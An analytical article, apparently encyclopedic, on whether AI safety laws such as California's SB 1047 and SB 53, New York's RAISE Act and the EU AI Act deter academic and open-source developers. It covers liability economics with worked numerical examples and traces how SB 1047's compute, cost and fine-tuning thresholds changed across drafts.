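# Chilling effects of AI safety regulation on academic research and open-source development

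## What is claimed, and who could be deterred

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written safety rules for developers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Critics say these rules also deter university researchers, open-source contributors and small experimenters, whom the legislators did not intend to regulate. Supporters answer that the legal definitions exclude these groups.

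The dispute took shape around SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly for a reason nearly opposite to the critics' complaint. He wrote that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

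The complaint continued after the bill failed. In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on models that anyone can download. They argued that such limits would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes the related argument that government restriction is now a greater risk than the security of open models. Both texts warn about restrictions that governments might adopt, which is different from claiming that laws already passed have stopped anyone's work.

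### Chilling and deterring

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful activity that a rule does not target, because they fear liability, cost or error in how officials apply the rule. The term comes from American free-speech law. Youn (2013), citing Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), defines it as the "indirect effect" of a government action that deters a speaker from exercising her rights. In one case Youn discusses, opponents of a petition planned to publish the signatories' names. Signing was legal, but the signatories said that disclosure exposed them to harassment by private persons and that this risk deterred them from political activity.

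Most laws are meant to deter someone, and that intended deterrence is not a chilling effect. If a company finds in testing that its new model would help a stranger build a weapon, and a safety law leads the company to hold the model back, the law has worked as intended. If a doctoral student decides not to publish a small translation model because of the same law, that is a chilling effect, since society loses the model without becoming safer. Some cases fall in between. A company may keep a large, safe model private because it cannot be sure of meeting the law's duties. Some of that caution is intended, because the law targets the company, but releasing the model would have been lawful and harmless.

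American courts treat chilling effects as a special concern of free speech law. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that in other areas of constitutional law, judges have very rarely struck down an otherwise valid law because it might deter protected behaviour. So a critic who says an AI law has a chilling effect is usually using a legal term to make a policy argument.

### The people at issue

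A university group may train its own model from scratch. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) through a very long series of calculations. Training compute is the number of those calculations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Legislators use it as a rough proxy for how capable a model will be. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two of the state laws that followed SB 1047, both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), uses the same threshold. At a thousand trillion operations a second, one processor would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand processors would take just under four months.

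Many more people fine-tune. They download a finished model and train it a little further on new data, such as court judgments or texts in a minority language, usually with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Because the result is a derivative of someone else's model, lawmakers have to decide whether the company that did nearly all of the training or the person who did the last small part is responsible for it.

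Fine-tuners depend on a company, university or public consortium to release a model's weights. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. An open-source model also has a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which published a definition for AI in 2024, also asks for the training code and enough detail about the data for others to build something similar. Meta's Llama models are open-weight but not open-source in this sense, because their licence prohibits some uses. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, offers legal exemptions to "open-source" models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) observes that the definition remains ambiguous, so a developer who calls a model open-source may not qualify for the exemptions.

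Volunteer contributors repair or extend the software that other people use to train and run models, but may never train a model themselves. Some researchers only use models that others release. They need the weights if they want to look inside a model or repeat an experiment on a copy that no company has altered since the first run. Rules for developers impose no duties on these researchers, but can still affect them through the decisions of the people who supply their models.

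### Forms of legal exposure

If someone uses a published model to break into a hospital's computers, strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the parties argue in court about what a careful developer would have done. A civil penalty is a fine that a public authority seeks when a developer breaks a statutory duty, for instance by failing to report an incident, whether or not anyone was harmed. Compliance duties require documents, tests and reports, which take time and money even if the developer never harms anyone or pays a fine. A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions.

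SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. New York's RAISE Act relies on reporting and disclosure duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU AI Act's maximum fines are higher, at €35 million for prohibited uses of AI and €15 million for breaches of certain rules on high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2025). The paper adds that fines written mainly for companies can also reach public bodies such as universities. These are maximums, and the largest applies to conduct such as social scoring, which is far from what most academics do. But the economic argument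 for expecting a chilling effect starts from the fact that a person who gives a model away earns nothing from it to offset even a small chance of a large fine.

### Three routes to a chill

The simplest route is coverage, where the rule applies to people its drafters did not have in mind. Free-speech lawyers use a similar concept, overbreadth, for a law that regulates substantially more speech than the constitution allows. One AI example is Bloom, a multilingual model that a large collaboration of volunteer researchers released in 2022. Wernick and Meding list it, along with Llama and DeepSeek's R1, among the models that might count as general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. If a similar team released a similar model now, and no exemption applied, it would have to complete paperwork designed for a commercial provider. A team with no compliance staff might decide not to begin. Legislators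 can reduce this risk with an exemption, as New York has done for qualifying academic research by the state's accredited colleges and universities, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Uncertainty about a rule can deter people whom the rule does not cover. EBSCO's *Chilling effect* explains that vague limits on speech discourage lawful as well as unlawful speech because they do not make clear what is allowed. Large machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, but a doctoral student in Europe who wants to upload a general-purpose model alongside a conference paper may be unsure whether the EU AI Act applies. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding argue that this exemption does not extend to publication, because uploading a model may amount to placing it on the market,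 which in EU law can happen free of charge. It must happen in the course of a "commercial activity", and they find the meaning of that phrase ambiguous too.

Wernick and Meding's reading is contested. They themselves quote the European Commission's statement that the Act does not apply to research before a system reaches the market, and another scholar's view that it largely leaves research alone. Their paper is a legal argument and does not count how many students withheld a model. But disagreement between two careful readers may create enough uncertainty to deter a student, who cannot wait for a court to settle the question.

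The remaining route is lost access. If a safety law leads a company to keep its weights private, a laboratory that studied the company's earlier models has no new weights to study. The laboratory has lost an input because the company grew cautious, but strictly speaking it has not been chilled, since it owes no duty and fears no fine. China's proposal of new export controls in October 2026 showed how much research depends on other people's releases. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, wrote that a cut-off could be devastating for the start-ups and research institutions that have turned to Chinese open-weight models. That threat came from trade policy rather than safety law, but the research depends on outside releases in both cases.

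Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements weigh most on small businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states. He added that differing definitions of AI products could leave developers unsure of their legal position. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both points, which are predictions by an industry representative, but gives no example of a withdrawal.

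The supporters' answer addresses some of the three routes better than others. If a definition really does exclude university groups and hobbyists, it resolves the concern about coverage. It reduces uncertainty only to the extent that those people can understand the definition or afford someone to interpret it for them. It does not address lost access, because the company that withholds its weights may be exactly the company the law was written to cover.

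### What would count as evidence

Showing a chilling effect requires comparing what people did under a rule with what they would have done without it. Researchers cannot observe the latter, so they have to estimate it from the behavior of the same people before the rule began, similar people in places where it does not apply, or developers just below a threshold, who can be compared with those just above it. Counting new models is not enough, because releases in a fast-growing field can rise even while a law suppresses some of them.

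Companies can also withhold models for reasons other than regulation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. A company with that worry would keep its weights private with or without a safety law. Anyone who blames regulation for a missing release has to rule out such motives.

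A harder problem is that a model that was never uploaded leaves behind no download page, no rejected application and usually no memo. *Chilling Effect* (Karst, 1986) describes the same gap in the courts. People who are too afraid to speak are never prosecuted, so they cannot challenge the law themselves, and the defendant who does appear stands in for them. Surveys and interviews can recover some of the missing cases, but they ask people to report what they would have done, and those most eager to answer may have a stake in the result. Without records, a real loss can go unnoticed, and a claim of loss is hard to disprove even if it is false.

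American judges disagree about how much proof of a chilling effect to require. In *Laird v. Tatum*, a case about army surveillance of domestic political groups, the Supreme Court held that allegations of a "subjective 'chill'" could not replace a specific harm or a specific threat of one. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, it struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their donors to the state, and Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the plaintiffs had not needed to show any actual burden. *Chill* compares these cases and finds no consistent test. For AI policy, the stricter standard seems better, at least when deciding whether a law does more harm than good. A law's wording can give good reason to expect some deterrence, but it cannot show how many projects were lost.

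Some precise figures also come from assumptions rather than a real comparison. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws with a federal one would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

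The dates of the laws limit what anyone could have observed so far:

- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- **August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **January 2026:** California's SB 53 enters into force.
- **August 2026:** The European Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models.
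- **January 2027:** New York's RAISE Act takes effect. Illinois' SB 315, which adds independent audits, starts at the same time, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports.

SB 1047 never took effect, so it can provide evidence only of what people predicted and any precautions they took while it was pending. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the EU had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for four months. A research project can easily take longer than either period from first plan to published model, so there would be little sign yet of projects that people decided not to start.

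## Why liability could deter people who give their models away

Economists' standard results on how liability changes behavior assume that whoever creates a risk also keeps most of the benefit. This is not true of a university group that posts a model for anyone to download.

### Care and activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished how carefully a potential injurer acts from how much they engage in the activity. He judged each liability rule by the benefits people get from their activities, minus the losses from accidents and the cost of preventing them. Under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they ignore those accidents when deciding how far to drive, and they drive too much. Under strict liability, they pay for every pedestrian they injure, so they take care and also skip trips that are worth less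 to them than the damages they expect to pay. Taxi drivers would raise their fares to cover these damages, and passengers would take fewer rides. Strict liability gives the better result in this simple case, where only the injurer can reduce the risk.

That ranking depends on who gets the benefits. The driver enjoys the trip and the taxi driver collects the fare, but someone who gives a model away collects nothing from the people who use it. Suppose a release brings its developer a private gain *b* and the public a benefit *e*, costs *c* to prepare with due care, and still creates an expected harm *h* (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). The release is good for society if *b + e > c + h*. Under strict liability, the developer releases only if *b > c + h*, which leaves out the public benefit. Under negligence, a careful developer releases if *b > c*, which leaves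 out both the public benefit and the expected harm. These two omissions partly cancel. If the public benefit is larger than the expected harm, negligence brings the developer's decision closer to what is best for society, which reverses Shavell's ranking.

Some developers recover part of the public benefit. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) presents an economic model in which a company that opens a language model gives up immediate sales but can use outsiders' improvements in its own products. In Habibi's data on major releases, large technology companies were about 20% more likely than other for-profit developers to open a model, other things being equal, which fits this account. Habibi also found that research activity among language-model researchers rose after Meta released LLaMA, which is evidence that open releases benefit others. A university laboratory has no line of products to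 improve, and although the citations and reputation it gains are valuable, it cannot use them to pay damages.

The same asymmetry affects the choice between open and closed release. A company that sells access to a model can add the cost of liability to its price, as the taxi drivers do with their fares. If it publishes the weights for free, it has no price to raise. A rule that treats both kinds of release the same may therefore lead the company to keep selling access but stop publishing the weights, and researchers who relied on them would lose access.

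### A release in numbers

Suppose a laboratory would gain $50,000 from releasing a model, perhaps through a better chance at a grant, and the release is worth another $5 million to the public. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the release leads to $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $5,000. Even if the laboratory had to pay for all of that harm, it would still expect to gain $45,000, so it would release the model. If a law also required $200,000 of tests and paperwork, the laboratory would expect to lose $155,000 and would not release it.

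Next, suppose the risk is a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, about twice what the release is worth, so the laboratory should keep the model private. But if it has only $1 million in assets, it cannot pay more than that, whatever a court orders. Its expected payment is $10,000, so it still expects to gain from releasing the model and does so. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

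| Situation | Net value to society of releasing | Net value to the laboratory | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, liability only | +$5,045,000 | +$45,000 | Releases |
| Low risk, plus $200,000 compliance cost | +$4,845,000 | −$155,000 | Withholds |
| High risk, laboratory can pay in full | −$4,950,000 | −$9,950,000 | Withholds |
| High risk, laboratory has $1 million | −$4,950,000 | +$40,000 | Releases |

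Liability deters too little in the last row because the laboratory is poor, but it can deter a rich laboratory too much. A university that could pay the full $500 million would withhold the model once the chance of harm rose above 1 in 10,000, because its expected payment would then exceed its $50,000 gain. The release would still benefit society on balance until the chance reached about 1 in 100, so strict liability would stop a worthwhile release whenever the chance fell between those two figures.

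For the laboratory with $1 million, by contrast, the low-risk release carries an expected payment of only $10. If the laboratory weighs risks by their average cost, as Shavell's model assumes, the threat of a catastrophic judgment hardly deters it, and almost all of the deterrence comes from the cost of compliance. Many people would dread bankruptcy more than the $10 figure suggests, but the calculation still gives some reason to doubt that enormous potential damages would stop a hobbyist with few assets. A wealthy university with cautious lawyers seems easier to deter.

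The $200,000 is four times what the laboratory gains. For a company that expects to earn $20 million from a model, the same bill would be 1% of its earnings. Fixed costs are therefore largest for small actors relative to what they gain, but this holds only if the duty costs everyone about the same. A duty that applies only to companies above a revenue threshold, or one that costs less for smaller models, would not have this effect.

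If the tests revealed the 1% risk and the law then barred the release, society would avoid a net loss of almost $5 million for $200,000 in compliance costs. A duty that applies before release can stop a developer who could never pay for the harm, which liability cannot do. But it also imposes costs on the developers of harmless models. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, preferred liability as the main regulatory tool. They criticised the draft EU AI Act for advance requirements, such as error-free data, that they thought unrealistic and likely to discourage investment. Their preference makes most sense for harms that a developer could pay for, and is much less convincing for a billion-dollar catastrophe caused by a small laboratory.

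### Uncertain standards

The discussion so far has been about a developer who knows what the law requires. Under negligence the developer may not know, because judges and juries decide what "reasonable care" means after the harm has occurred. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) analysed how this uncertainty affects a defendant who wants to maximise profit. Their better-known article on the subject is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

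Let *x* be how risky the defendant's conduct is. The defendant gains *B(x)* from it, and other people suffer an expected loss *L(x)*. The best level for society, *x\**, is where a little more risk would add as much to the loss as to the gain. The defendant does not know where a court will set the limit, only the probability *F(x)* that a court will find conduct of that riskiness unlawful. If a liable defendant must pay the whole loss, its expected profit is

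*B(x) − F(x)L(x)*

and the effect on that profit of taking slightly more risk, starting from *x\**, is

*[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)*

where the prime marks stand for rates of change. The first term is positive and pushes the defendant towards too much risk, because with some probability it will escape liability and someone else will bear the additional harm. The second term pushes the other way. Extra caution lowers the chance of having to pay anything at all, so a defendant may buy caution that prevents very little harm.

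Suppose a developer has done a sensible amount of testing. The expected harm is $50,000, and there is a 40% chance that a court would call the testing inadequate, so the developer expects to pay $20,000. Another $10,000 of testing would reduce the harm by only $2,000, but it would look thorough and cut the chance of losing to 10%. The expected payment would fall to $4,800, so the developer buys the tests, even though they cost five times as much as the harm they prevent. If the extra tests would instead prevent $20,000 of harm but not impress a court, the chance of losing would stay at 40%. The tests would save the developer only $8,000, which is less than they cost, so it would skip them.

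Legal uncertainty can lead defendants to take too much care or too little, depending on the size of the loss and how courts calculate damages. Calfee and Craswell show that defendants can be too cautious even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. The incentive to be cautious is strongest when the total loss is large and rises only slowly as the defendant takes less care. A catastrophe involving an AI model might fit this description if a small lapse in testing made the developer liable for all of the damage. If the developer pays only for the additional harm that its lapse caused, this incentive disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little care. So a legislature that worries about overcaution could change how courts calculate damages without changing the standard of care.

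This theory is mostly about how much care people take, whereas a chilling effect is about whether they act at all. Baker and Raskolnikov help connect the two in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* by arguing that when uncertainty increases, a rational firm may change its precautions only slightly, but the greater chance that a regulator will object still reduces its profit. According to their 2017 summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, this happens when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to attract action. A firm earning millions can absorb the loss, but someone who expected to gain very little from releasing a model may decide not to release it.

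Schauer's 1978 theory of the chilling effect applies the same reasoning to speech. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) quotes his argument that even people who know their conduct is lawful must, if rational, consider that a court might decide otherwise and count the cost of defending themselves. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case, that officials' critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" if they doubted that they could prove the truth in court or feared the expense. For the hypothetical laboratory, a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million to defend would wipe out its $50,000 gain, even if the laboratory were certain to win.

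Penney thinks this account gets the psychology wrong. He cites many experiments in which people do not weigh costs and benefits as deterrence theory assumes, and notes that people often know too little about a law for its penalties to affect them. His own theory is that chilling effects work largely through social conformity, and that more personal threats have more effect. If he is right, the calculations above could overstate deterrence in some cases and understate it in others. A hobbyist who has never heard of a statute will not be deterred by it, however large the fines. A doctoral student might abandon a lawful release because a supervisor seemed uneasy, without calculating the legal risk. The economic theory is better at identifying which rules would give people a reason to hold back than at predicting who will do so.

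### What existing law already does

Developers face some of this liability risk even without an AI statute. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, applies unless a legislature says otherwise. While California's SB 1047 was pending, Lawfare noted that courts could already hear negligence claims against AI developers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that no American law protects software in general from liability. Section 230, a federal statute, shields websites from claims over what their users post, but it does not cover software as such.

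Most claims over a released model would probably allege negligence. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) writes that courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues against requiring that they be uncommon. It is much less clear how courts would treat a developer whose model a stranger misused. According to an analysis reposted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2024), some courts would probably decline to hold the developer liable even for foreseeable misuse. It adds that states may disagree, as they have over guns, so a careless developer could face costly suits in many places at once.

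A new law should therefore be judged by the legal exposure it adds. If developers already owe reasonable care and a statute repeats that duty, as SB 1047 largely did, the damages they could owe victims may hardly change. The statute can still add paperwork and civil penalties. A 1% chance of a $1 million penalty for a late report has an expected cost of $10,000, twice the laboratory's expected harm in the low-risk case.

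A statute can also reduce exposure by spelling out what counts as reasonable care. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes relying on tort law for frontier development, partly because judges and juries with no particular expertise would probably write the first real standards. That argument applies to SB 1047, which the paper counts as a liability-first law, but it also applies to having no law, because rejecting a bill leaves developers with the uncertainty they already had. Penney's point about awareness may explain why a new bill feels so different from having no law. Few volunteers think about negligence law when they upload a model, but a bill in the news can alarm them even if it adds little to their existing risk.

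### The case for covering open models

The public benefit of open models is a reason to exempt their developers from liability. The main objection is that an open release is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that once people have downloaded the weights, a developer cannot withdraw every copy or ensure that every copy receives a safety update. Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards. A company that discovers a serious problem in a closed model can switch it off or restrict access, which limits the harm to what has already happened. The developer of an open model has to get the decision right before release, so there is a good argument for asking more of it at that stage.

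How much more depends on what is already available. The same report describes broad agreement that the relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a danger compared with existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. In the earlier example, a release had a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. If an equally capable model were already free to download, anyone intent on misuse could use that one, and the new release might add almost nothing to the danger. The case for covering open models is therefore strongest for the most capable ones and weak for a student's translation model. A drawback of this measure is that each release makes the next one look harmless, although together they may have raised the risk considerably.

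*Beyond the Binary* (2026) seeks a middle course it calls selective openness, partly because future models may be both more capable and harder to govern. An exemption written for today's open models would also cover those future ones unless it included a limit.

### Changing the sums

Under a negligence rule, a laboratory that takes reasonable care is not liable, and a court deciding what was reasonable can weigh the value of the conduct to other people, which strict liability ignores. But it is unclear what reasonable care means for a model that its developer cannot monitor after release. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, developers will always be able to apply stronger safety and security measures to closed models than to open ones. A court that used closed models as its benchmark might treat publishing the weights as careless in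 itself, but the same laboratory could win if the court compared its release with other open releases.

Insurance could help with both kinds of error. A policy for the low-risk release, sold at cost, would be $5,000, and the laboratory could buy it and still gain from releasing. If the law required full insurance, the policy for the high-risk release would cost about $10 million, and the laboratory's lack of assets would no longer matter. But insurers would have to know these probabilities, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. An insurer that feared the low-risk model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $500 million harm would charge $500,000, and the laboratory would not release the model. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that lawmakers should consider the availability of insurance when deciding how much liability is reasonable.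 On that view, they would need to find out what insurance small developers can buy before making it compulsory.

A safe harbour gives the laboratory certainty, but the laboratory must pay to meet its conditions. If they cost $20,000 to meet, it still gains $30,000 and can release its model without fear of a lawsuit. If they cost $200,000, the safe harbour is useless to it, although a large company may welcome one. A safe harbour also leaves victims less protected, because a developer that has met the conditions has little legal reason to fix a danger that the drafters did not foresee.

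Exempting open-source AI from liability is the simplest remedy and the most disputed. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems to encourage the open-source ecosystem, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, disagrees and compares special treatment for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from suits over harm they caused. He argues that donating something useful to the public does not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring due care.

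Choi is persuasive that developers should take care even when they give their models away. A charity hospital should sterilise its instruments, and a laboratory should check a model for serious dangers if it can do so cheaply. But his argument does not settle whether the laboratory should also have to spend $200,000 on compliance. Lawmakers could keep the duty of care for everyone and exempt small or non-commercial developers only from the paperwork. A high-risk laboratory that caused a catastrophe would still owe damages it could not pay, so this compromise works only if the exempt developers are unlikely to cause one.

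Other proposals vary liability by risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a plan by Wong, for the R Street Institute, that would give developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, broad protection from liability when third parties misuse the models. Higher-risk models would presumably get less. In the worked example, this would protect the first release and leave the second exposed, but someone would have to tell the two apart before either causes harm. A full risk assessment for every model would bring back the fixed cost that the exemption is meant to remove. Training compute is a cruder test, but a developer can calculate it at little expense before deciding whether to release.

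## California's SB 1047: who each version of the bill would have covered

Every draft of SB 1047 used training compute as its main test, but the drafts differed in what else could bring a model under the law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) on February 7, 2024, and it went through ten rounds of amendments before both houses passed it at the end of August. The version they passed covered only models that were expensive as well as large, and it set a less demanding standard of care.

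| | February 7 | May 16 | June 5 | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10²⁶ operations, or enough to match a 2024 model of that size | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations; regulators could change the number from 2027 |
| Cost test | None | None | Compute worth over $100 million | Compute worth over $100 million |
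| Fine-tuned models | Always a derivative | Always a derivative | A derivative unless fine-tuning took over 25% of the original compute | A new covered model if someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million |
| Duties before training | Certify that the model will be safe, or adopt security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol | Same choice | Same choice | Security measures, shutdown capability and safety protocol for every covered model |
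| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities | Same as February | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Maximum civil penalty for developers | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% for later violations | Same as February | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | Same as June, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Enforcer | Attorney general, advised by a new Frontier Model Division | Same as February | Same as February | Attorney general |

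### Coverage by performance

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". It would also have covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform similarly on common benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Another clause covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

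The words "in 2024" were confusing because they might have limited the compute test to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, says that the drafters had left them in by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. By May the words were back, but with a different function. The second test now covered models trained with enough compute to match or exceed the expected performance of a 10²⁶ model from 2024, so the performance standard would stay fixed while training methods improved.

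If better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance every year, matching the 2024 standard would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 2028 and less than 10²⁴ in 2031. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million and prices stayed the same, the 2028 model would cost about $6 million to train and the 2031 model less than $1 million. The rate is hypothetical, but under Wiener's approach any steady improvement would eventually have extended coverage to universities and small companies whose work was far from the most advanced of its time. The approach had a rationale, since a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 would be no less dangerous in 2031 because it was cheaper to train.

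As *thoughts on sb 1047* explains, developers under the early drafts would first work out whether a planned model was covered, and could then try to claim an exemption if it was harmless. They had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability", meaning that it would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. One way to qualify was to expect the model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that was already exempt. This would have become easier as more models qualified, but developers had to certify their reasoning under penalty of perjury before the model existed, which might well make a professor hesitate.

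The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 that prevented developers from training advanced models at all, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). This was an exaggeration, because developers without the exemption could still train a model once they had adopted the required safeguards. But the committee agreed that the timing was confusing and thought it made little sense to fully exempt some very large models. Its June amendments removed the exemption. After that, developers had the full set of duties for every covered model, so the definition of a covered model mattered even more.

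### The $100 million test

On June 5, the California Legislature deleted the performance test and added a cost test. The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. This made little difference to who would be covered in 2024. In February, the law firm Akin Gump had already written in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that systems above the compute threshold cost more than $100 million to train. The privacy committee estimated in June that the most advanced models had used only about a tenth of the threshold amount.

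The $100 million threshold would have had its main effect later, as computing prices fell. If cloud prices halved, a 10²⁶ model would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before being covered. The May text would have covered cheaper models as technology progressed, whereas the June text would have covered only increasingly large models as prices fell. The committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the law if models that cost less than $100 million turned out to be dangerous.

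The test used market prices rather than what a developer had paid. A university that trained a model on donated or publicly funded machines would have had to value the computing at cloud rates. Salaries and data costs would not have counted. The final text used prices at the start of training, so a later price rise could not have brought an uncovered project under the bill. A developer could therefore have used its computing budget to work out whether it was covered, without predicting how well the model would perform.

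### Who answers for a modified model

The February and May texts defined a derivative as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. The definition excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* notes that the bill freed developers from many of its requirements for derivative models.

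Before releasing a covered model that lacked the safety exemption, the original developer would have had to take reasonable measures to prevent people from using the model or a derivative to cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters on its list. It would also have had to guard against people using its model to create a dangerous derivative. Neither text limited how far someone could change a model before it stopped being a derivative. A rich company could have downloaded open weights, trained them with more compute than the original developer had used, and still have produced only a derivative. The company would have avoided most of the duties, while the original developer remained responsible for guarding against the result.

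The June 5 text set the cut-off for fine-tuning at 25% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the cut-off was 5 × 10²⁵, and it was higher for larger models. Fine-tuners could not calculate it without knowing how much compute the original developer had used, so the bill required that developer to give them the information they needed. Later in June, the privacy committee proposed a fixed cut-off of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which fine-tuners could check against their own records.

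The California Legislature added a cost test for fine-tuning in the final text. Fine-tuners would have become developers of a new covered model only if they started from a covered model, used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on compute at market prices. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10²⁵ would cost about $30 million, so the cost test would have made no difference until prices fell by two-thirds or regulators lowered the compute threshold.

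Under the committee's June proposal, a new state body could change the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, and fine-tuning did not have to meet a minimum cost to be covered. Regulators who decided that small amounts of fine-tuning were dangerous could have lowered the threshold until it covered ordinary fine-tuners of very large models. The committee had assured readers that the bill would affect only models with more than $100 million of training compute, but this overlooked models that became covered through fine-tuning. The $10 million minimum largely fixed this problem.

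The committee also doubted that compute was a good way to divide responsibility. It cited a leaked figure, which it warned might be unreliable, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training. Someone could alter a released model while staying far below the threshold, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The committee thought it unclear whether any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of changes.

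The legislature set a high threshold and added a minimum cost, which kept more fine-tuners from becoming regulated developers but left more of the risk with the original developer who released the weights.

The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 was not a covered model, and it was a derivative only if someone combined it with other software. The drafters probably meant to include cheap fine-tuning, as the June proposal had done. Students and start-ups would not have become developers under either reading, but the company that released the original model could not have been sure how far its duties extended. A court might have chosen the broader reading, because the bill instructed judges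 to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. Under both readings, the company would have had to test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning.

### Shutting down a released model

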